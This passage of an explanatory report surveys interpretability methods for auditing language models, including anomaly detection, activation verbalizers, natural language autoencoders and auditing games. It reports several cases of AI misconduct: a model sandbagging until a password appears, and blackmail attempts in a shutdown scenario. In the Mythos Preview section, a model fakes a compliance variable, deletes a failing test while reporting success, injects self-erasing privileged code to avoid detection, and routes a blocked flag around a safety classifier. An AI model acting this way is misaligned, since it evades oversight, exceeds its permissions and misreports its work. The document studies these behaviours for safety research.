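Another approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, tries to avoid both the label and the explanation. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed checking whether a model produces its behavior on a new input for the same reasons as on inputs that people trust. The method only has to detect that the reasons have changed, without identifying what changed.

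The simplest detectors learn what activations normally look like. Researchers run the model on trusted inputs, record the activations, and compute their average μ and their covariance Σ, a table of how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. For a new activation h, they compute

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far h lies from the average, relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers that each average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that have a correlation of 0.9. The activation (1.5, 1.5) has an unsquared distance of about 1.5 and looks normal. The activation (1.5, −1.5) has an unsquared distance of about 6.7, because the two numbers almost never differ this much, even though neither is unusual by itself. A detector would flag it without anyone knowing what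 either number stands for.

This suits Model B, which follows the rules only when it detects a test. If the trusted inputs are the tests it passed, its internal activity should look different in ordinary use, when it switches to the other rule. But ordinary use also differs from tests in topic, length and style, and a detector that responds to every difference will flag nearly everything. If the researchers add ordinary conversations to the trusted set to stop these false alarms, they may include the bad behavior in their definition of normal.

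In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many detectors on models that other researchers had trained to make systematic errors only when a particular name appeared in the prompt. Some detectors separated the two kinds of prompt very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and his colleagues concluded that the method may be good enough for low-stakes use, but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

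Anomaly detection still depends on people in two ways. Before the detector runs, they choose the trusted inputs, so they must already be confident that the model behaved well on those inputs for acceptable reasons. After it runs, they decide whether a flagged case is dangerous or merely new. The detector outputs a distance, such as 6.7, but not its cause, so the reviewer has to turn to the model's output, a probe, a label or a circuit.

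## Descriptions of internal states written by models

A reviewer who gets a distance of 6.7 from an anomaly detector would prefer a sentence about what the model was doing. Since late 2025, several groups have trained language models to take an activation as input and describe it in English. The reader no longer has to interpret a score, a feature or a graph, but still needs a reason to believe the description.

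### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept another model's activations and answer questions about them. In their leading example, the model being examined had learned to play the game Taboo, in which it steers the user toward a secret word without writing it. An oracle given that model's activations identified both the secret word, "tree", and the aim of the game.

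Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. In one training example, a user asks the assistant to build a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers a question about how the assistant engages the user. Researchers can check its answer against the user's request. Karvonen and colleagues added classification tasks and practice at predicting the surrounding text, and each addition improved the results. Researchers hope the skill carries over to questions nobody can check.

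Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found two problems. Rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles confidently made up answers. When asked about a model's reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle offered an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The researchers suspect that their minimal training recipe made both problems worse, but any question gives an oracle a cue to build a plausible answer around.

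Another difficulty is text inversion, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. An oracle might reconstruct the passage around an activation and answer from that, as anyone with the transcript could. It would then score well on many tests without revealing anything that the transcript lacks.

### Natural language autoencoders

In a paper Anthropic published in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly describe a method that requires no questions, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation, ĥ. Training pushes ĥ as close to h as possible. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English in place of the list of feature strengths.

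The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The researchers replace the numbers that normally represent a placeholder token in that prompt with h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads these passages inside another fixed prompt, using only the layers up to the one that h came from. A learned adjustment then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into ĥ.

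Both copies learn to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², but by different methods. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to better predict each original activation from its text. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward. For example, if one description of an activation leads to an error of 0.2 and another to an error of 0.5, the rewards are −0.2 and −0.5, and training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

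The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing h̄ would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that stop at a random point and write down what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They then train the two copies to convert between those summaries and the real activations. This warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's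 writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The verbalizer is first trained on another model's guesses about what matters in a text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### What the checks found

The team trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It tested them in five settings where it could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Scores rose over training for all three, though sometimes only slightly; the Opus 4.6 version went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that only read the input would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions become more informative with training, but not that they contain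 information missing from the text.

The researchers also tested whether the two copies used a private code. If the verbalizer encoded hidden information in word choice or order, paraphrasing the text, shuffling its passages or translating it into French should make the reconstruction much worse. Each change lowered the FVE only a little.

The most convincing evidence comes from cases that the team confirmed independently of the descriptions. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

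In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram used for the Dallas question, showed the same thing.

The reconstructor also makes it easy to edit a description and convert the edit into a change in the activation. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The intervention worked about half the time, and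 the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might only have made the model more likely to write that word. A further experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference to the model, odd answers became much more common. They conclude that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. But the original behavior was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

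Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this state affects the choice but doubt that the experiment shows that it is a belief. The same edit would have the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or only a disposition toward certain outputs.

### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false claims. In the rabbit example, the verbalizer's description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the text. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to extract claims about the text from many descriptions and check them against the original. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to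 the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true.

The researchers therefore look for themes and repetition, and give little weight to single details. This is sensible for claims about the text, where they measured how well it works. They did not measure this for claims about what the model was thinking, because they had nothing to check those claims against. Repetition could mislead in that case, because a verbalizer that habitually misreads the model would repeat the same error at many tokens.

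### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, and the resulting paper examines whether the model recognized tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

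The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description of the model's internal state at each one. They flagged a transcript if a language model judged that any of its descriptions expressed awareness of a test. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

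The 5% line comes from a comparison with ordinary use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding tool, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The method flags a transcript if the judge marks any one of its 50 descriptions positive, so even a judge that wrongly marked one description in a thousand would flag about 4.9% of transcripts by mistake. The low rate on Claude.ai shows that errors were rarer than that in everyday conversation, but benchmark text gives the verbalizer more opportunity to mention benchmarks.

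Two of the researchers labeled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated judge 97% of the time. This shows that the judge's labels match how people read the descriptions, but not that the descriptions are true.

To check the method, the researchers changed conditions that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. They compared tests with real use, rewrote prompts to be more realistic, and steered the model's activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measured rate of test recognition moved as expected, although some differences after rewriting were within noise. The researchers conclude that the method detects unstated recognition of tests, but they warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

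Šekrst and Geld see this as evidence that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. They argue that it does not show that the state is a belief about being tested, because a state that tracked artificial wording would respond to the same changes. The same doubt applies to the evaluation awareness probe. It is easier to overlook when the state is described in words, because the verbalizer's output already includes an interpretation.

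The paper also reports a test of automated auditors on a model whose hidden objective was already known. Other researchers had trained this version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that auditors with natural language autoencoders discovered the objective 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had planted it, compared with less than 3% for auditors without the autoencoders, even with other interpretability tools.

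Most attempts still failed, and two details limit the result. The researchers had revised the grading rules to credit evidence from internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer covered some of the odd habits that followed from the objective but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who had picked that layer would have missed the explanation.

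### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) when it suspects a test and (0, 1) when it does not. A truthful verbalizer writes "suspects a test" for (1, 0) and "sees an ordinary request" for (0, 1), and the reconstructor learns to convert each phrase back. If the verbalizer swaps the two phrases, the reconstructor can learn the swapped code just as easily, so the training error is still zero even though every description is false.

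The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely, because the verbalizer begins by using words in their normal sense. However, Claude wrote the warm-start summaries from the text alone, so they can teach the verbalizer to describe a passage's topic, such as Korean history, but not what any activation does inside the network.

Partly false descriptions are the more realistic worry. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description claiming that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second claim, which is the one an auditor cares about, is rewarded only for moving ĥ closer to h, so a false account of the state's purpose would be rewarded equally if it moved ĥ just as close.

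An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this argument. They deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld infer that the score rewards closeness to the subject, and rewards truth only because true claims tend to be close. They add that if training punished false claims, these should become rarer as it proceeds, but their rate stayed roughly flat.

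Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found a related gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than his system did. One remedy is to judge each claim separately instead of giving the whole text a single score, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does. It also compares the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer with an independent one, which would not share a private code with the verbalizer.

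The descriptions sometimes contain information that the text does not. Under the definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, someone who reads activations can outdo someone who reads the transcript only where the activations hold information missing from the transcript, such as a secret instilled by fine-tuning. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 12 models fine-tuned to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without writing it. Verbalizers trained only on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The hints may have helped, since a person could guess "moon" from enough of them.

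Auditors would also save work if they didn't have to train a new verbalizer for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found that a verbalizer still works on lightly fine-tuned copies, although reconstruction was noticeably worse for the largest model only.

### Words a model is ready to say

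Some of what a model computes may not be expressible in words, and a verbalizer would then leave it out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) studies the boundary between what a model can and cannot put into words. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech, while most processing stays unconscious. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of brain circuits that adjust a reader's posture without the reader noticing. The researchers look for a similar division in language models and take no position on whether models have experiences.

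Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It uses a table of slopes for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Each entry of J measures how much one number in the final layer changes when one number in the activation h rises slightly. The researchers average these slopes over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens. If raising a number in h raises the score for "spider" with a slope of 3 in one context and 1 in another, the average slope is 2, so a value of 1.5 for that number adds 3 to the score. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's final step, which turns a last-layer activation into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words.

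The list uses the model's own vocabulary, so no one has to choose a concept, collect examples or write a label. The averaging separates a general readiness to produce a word from its use in a single prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lists with interventions that, like the California swap in the Dallas study, had a specific predicted result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the lists for its middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

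They also compared these word directions with the rest of the activation. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Word directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's representation. Swapping the word-direction part brought the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

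### What falls outside the workspace

Word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and much of what the model does does not depend on them. In one experiment, researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. For these tasks, the model used its knowledge of the language in a way that the lens does not capture.

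Similarly, removing the ten strongest word directions at every token barely reduced accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but the heaviest version of this removal cut accuracy to near zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step.

The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the words relate. The lists for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers cannot be interpreted either.

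The most important test for safety used the blackmail scenario. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lists included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional". The model then said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only part of the reason for its good behavior. But the intervention revealed a tendency to blackmail that the behavioral test had not shown.

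People still chose which words counted as recognition of a test. Removing "fake" and "fictional" might weaken the model's general ability to notice deception, which could change its behavior for reasons other than failing to recognize the test. Gurnee and colleagues caution that some strategic thinking may not pass through the workspace, and that a well-practiced misaligned behavior might bypass it, as the Spanish continuation did. A list without alarming words is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

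### What the reader still has to check

With these methods, people no longer have to define a concept before they look or name a feature afterwards. Instead, they read and judge the text the methods produce. They also have to choose which activations to read, because a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. If they choose badly, they can miss something important.

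Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them with other methods, as they did with the Russian replies and the rigged tool. Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is hardest to get where it matters most. Researchers can check a description against a hidden objective they trained into a model, but they don't know what hidden objectives, if any, a model they are about to release has.

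One proposal is to separate the parts of a description that identify an activation from the parts that claim to explain it, and to mark each explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. The proposal also includes publishing the error rate on claims that anyone can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate on claims that nobody can check. Another option is to test descriptions on recorded facts that the model does not report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine native languages, and asks the model about each writer in 32 ways to check that it cannot state the writer's native language.

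Fluent text makes such checks easy to skip. Anthropic introduced the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, although it acknowledged on the same page that the descriptions can be wrong. Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who takes the descriptions for a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of a suspicious one as proof of innocence. The blackmail evaluation in the Opus 4.6 audit is a counterexample, because the descriptions showed awareness of the test less often than the model's own writing did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but the descriptions did not mention the model's suspicion even at tokens next to where the model had written about it.

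## What internal evidence has added in real audits

Researchers score an auditing method by planting a hidden behavior in a model and seeing whether auditors can find it. They can tell what reading internals adds only if other auditors attempt the same task without access to the internals.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains models that hide something and another team tries to find out what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, in which the model hid an objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. This result doesn't show what reading the model's internals contributed, because a team can find such an objective by questioning the model, searching its training data or reading its activations. The same people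 also can't play again, since they now know the answer.

A game at the UK AI Security Institute compared these routes more directly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might confuse a detector. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers.

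The auditing team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three benign models. Its deception probes had done better than its other methods because they indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But the benign models' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the team could not tell which detections were real. Taylor and colleagues attribute the failure to relying too much on transcripts and prompting, where those habits also looked suspicious.

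The blue team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, including the one the team had missed. The same training sometimes also raised the benign models' scores, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The most effective method therefore required access to the weights, but nobody had to read them. One blue team and so few models are too small a sample to estimate any method's detection rate.

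### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an agent, which can start every audit afresh. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to adopt one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one always flatters the user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. The team planted each behavior in two ways, using either sample conversations that show it or 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models admitted the behavior when asked, so the team trained them to deny it, using two methods, one of which worked better. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two planting methods and two denial methods gave 56 models.

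The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target model and write the target's system prompt, and it had one extra tool in every condition except the baseline. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behavior. The auditor tested each target 16 times with each tool.

Some of the tools change only how the agent prompts the target. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply and lets the target continue. In user persona sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues plain text outside any conversation. Each has a scaffolded version, in which another model writes many different prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The white-box tools are sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles, two kinds of steering,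 and the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into word predictions as if that layer were the last.

The agent found the planted behavior in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0%, scaffolded user persona sampling to 53.2% and scaffolded prefilling to 51.6%. No white-box tool did as well overall, and steering the target toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

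White-box tools helped most on models that had learned the behavior from documents and had been trained less strongly to deny it, where the five tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned the behavior from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models trained more strongly to deny the behavior, they lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points. An auditor of a real model cannot know which of these cases it resembles.

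The scaffolded tools did best partly because they brought out traces of the training data. A model that has learned about itself from documents may write similar ones when it continues plain text, and scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models. The gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations. User persona sampling similarly exposed the model that favored Anthropic researchers. The target kept writing users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the target treated people from different laboratories. No white-box tool helped with this behavior.

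The scaffolded tools were also easier to use. Without scaffolding, the agent did no better with the same three techniques than by chatting, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The benchmark results therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it.

A tool can produce good evidence, judged on its own, without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one target model cheats at impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which bears directly on the cheating. But the agents could not work out what to suspect from this feature, and mostly asked general questions about puzzles and code without looking for that pattern.

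The agents also wasted time on false leads. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not committed, and the agents pursued these confessions instead of making their own inquiries.

In another case, the features did help the agent find the behavior. One target is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific legislation. On one version of this target, the agent found the behavior in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with sparse autoencoder features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But other tools worked better. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the scaffolded tools in 15.

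The main results concern one base model and an agent that is weak by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But the task may have been easier than a real audit. Earlier researchers found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a bad habit that grew out of ordinary training might be spread more widely.

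### When the model won't explain itself

A white-box tool may help only because it draws out what a better question would also have drawn out. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder and build a benchmark to control for it. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to follow known rules for yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy.

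Each input lists ten fields, and the rule depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might break the safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields.

GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the other 90 inputs. Accuracy is the share of the model's decisions that this procedure predicted correctly.

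Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the ten decisions already seen, V the model's own explanation, and W the tool's output. The best accuracy that anyone could reach with W exceeds the best without it by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The mutual information here measures the information about the decision that W adds to D, V and X. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 for a yes-or-no decision. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, W adds nothing, and no gain is possible however accurate the tool is.

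The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for the three groups of models. Random guessing would score about 50.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
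| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, auditors did best by reading the explanation. When the explanation was false or missing, gradients and relevance patching helped. Both methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. Relevance patching added 4.7 points when there was no explanation and 3.7 when the explanation was false, each with a margin of error of about two points either way. The logit lens, sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

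To find out why, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores each method gave to the fields in the car decisions. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained, but only about 2% for the logit lens and raw sparse autoencoder features. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. The scores from these two methods mostly reflected what the input was about, not what the model did with it.

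The gradient methods also had an advantage they would lack in a real audit. Every input came with ten named fields, so nobody had to name anything inside the model or guess what might matter. An auditor investigating why a model deceived someone would have no such list.

Even with this advantage, the gain was modest. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that used no language model and had no access to internals. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. So for those models, knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as access to internals. When the rule used four fields, relevance patching reached 60.8%, against 57.2% without it. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the method and gained one or two more points.

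### What internals revealed first in Claude Mythos Preview

Before releasing a model, developers audit it for behavior that nobody planted. The most detailed account of such an audit is the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features, steering and an activation verbalizer like the one in a natural language autoencoder. Some findings would have been hard to get from the transcripts, and others mainly added detail to what the transcripts already showed.

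Unspoken suspicion of tests is in the first group. The team took automated audits, in which another model puts Mythos Preview through invented situations, and removed those that openly mentioned evaluation. The verbalizer then described the activation at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns, and a language model judged whether the description indicated suspicion of a test. It found no sign of suspicion in 83.0% of turns and rated 9.4% ambiguous. The other 7.6% showed suspicion, which Mythos Preview usually did not mention in its own text.

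How often the model privately suspects a test depends heavily on the unit counted. *Section 4a*, part of a third-party digest of the card, reports that the model privately considers it may be under test in about 29% of audit transcripts. In the card, this figure refers to conversation branches, each of which is one conversation as the model sees it, and 71.3% of them showed no unspoken suspicion. Most complete investigations contained some unspoken suspicion, though Anthropic cautions that this share may be high partly because some investigations end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation openly.

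As a control, the team examined about 2,700 turns from 465 sessions in which Anthropic staff used the model for coding. Only seven turns, or 0.3%, showed unspoken suspicion. But these sessions differed from the audits in subject matter as well as in being real. In one audit, a simulated credit union customer gave subtle signs of planning suicide, and the model gently offered crisis resources. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as a person in distress, while the verbalizer described the exchange as an AI safety test. Determining whether that description reflects recognition of the test or only the sensitive subject would require running the verbalizer on similar messages from real customers. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of suspicion could be more common in high-stakes real use than in its coding sessions.

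The team also trained a probe to detect when the model recognized a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the judgments based on the verbalizer. Anthropic has more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged, including the credit union exchange. This is reasonable, although two unrelated measures would also agree on some transcripts by chance.

An auditor wants to know whether the model suspects a test and whether that suspicion makes it behave better. In the scenarios where unspoken suspicion was most common, the model's alignment scores did not differ obviously from those in other scenarios. The team also steered an earlier version of the model's activations away from each of three directions, derived from prompts about recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. It compared the effects with those of random directions,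 such as one derived from sentences about a train that arrived or left.

Steering away from these directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more often. Most of the increase was cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic notes that earlier models had shown a similar pattern.

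A behavioral test cannot produce this result, because it cannot make a model less suspicious without changing what the model reads. The experiment suggests that Mythos Preview scores well partly, but not mainly, because it recognizes tests. This conclusion holds only if the three directions capture most of that recognition, because the experiment would underestimate the effect if the model also recognized tests in some other way.

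The verbalizer's descriptions also showed that the model sometimes considered how its work would be graded without mentioning this in its writing. In one training task, the model used macros although the instructions forbade them, then added an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to True. Anyone who read the script could see that this was false, but the descriptions supplied a motive, which included tricking automatic checks.

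In another task, the model deleted a test file that its own change had broken and reported success. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned grading on about 10% of tokens, although the model never mentioned it in its text. Sparse autoencoder features from the same activations showed signs that the model knew it was breaking rules, but no sign that it was thinking about a grader. Anthropic thinks the verbalizer's descriptions are correct and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn a grader feature. That may be right, but a person had to decide which reading to trust. The team also did not test whether the unspoken reasoning affected what the model did.

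Internals also helped the team decide which transcripts to read. According to *Section 4b*, from the same digest, a pipeline repeatedly sampled transcripts from training and picked out those with extreme activations on features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It then clustered them and filtered for worrying behavior. For instance, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. *White-Box Interpretability*, the digest's page on methods, lists "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" among the feature labels. If a label is wrong, the pipeline will waste a reader's time or miss a transcript, but the error will not by itself lead to a false accusation, because a reader can check the conduct in the transcript.

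### What internals confirmed

In other cases, the transcript clearly showed the misconduct, and internal evidence mainly helped clarify what the model understood about it. The team studied several such episodes, mostly from earlier versions of Mythos Preview.

In the most striking case, the model lacked permission to edit certain files and found a way to inject code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file. It called its approach "sneaky" and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. It wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model arranged the cleanup, and the verbalizer described the cleanup as a way to avoid detection. This counts against the innocent explanation, though a careful reader of the transcript might have reached the same view, and the verbalizer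 may have been making the same inference.

Another episode shows more clearly what internals can add. The model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without disclosing this. It also widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious, writing that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Readers could see the dishonesty in what the model wrote, but not whether the broad search was deliberate. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the broad search was an accident. That inference relies on the absence of certain features, so it depends on the autoencoder having learned the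 relevant ones.

Internal readings can also suggest conflicting interpretations. In a third case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned to have the user add the flag later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote out the plan, although the text mentioned none of these. But the verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. The team concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone who had seen only the feature labels would probably have concluded that the model knew it was misbehaving.

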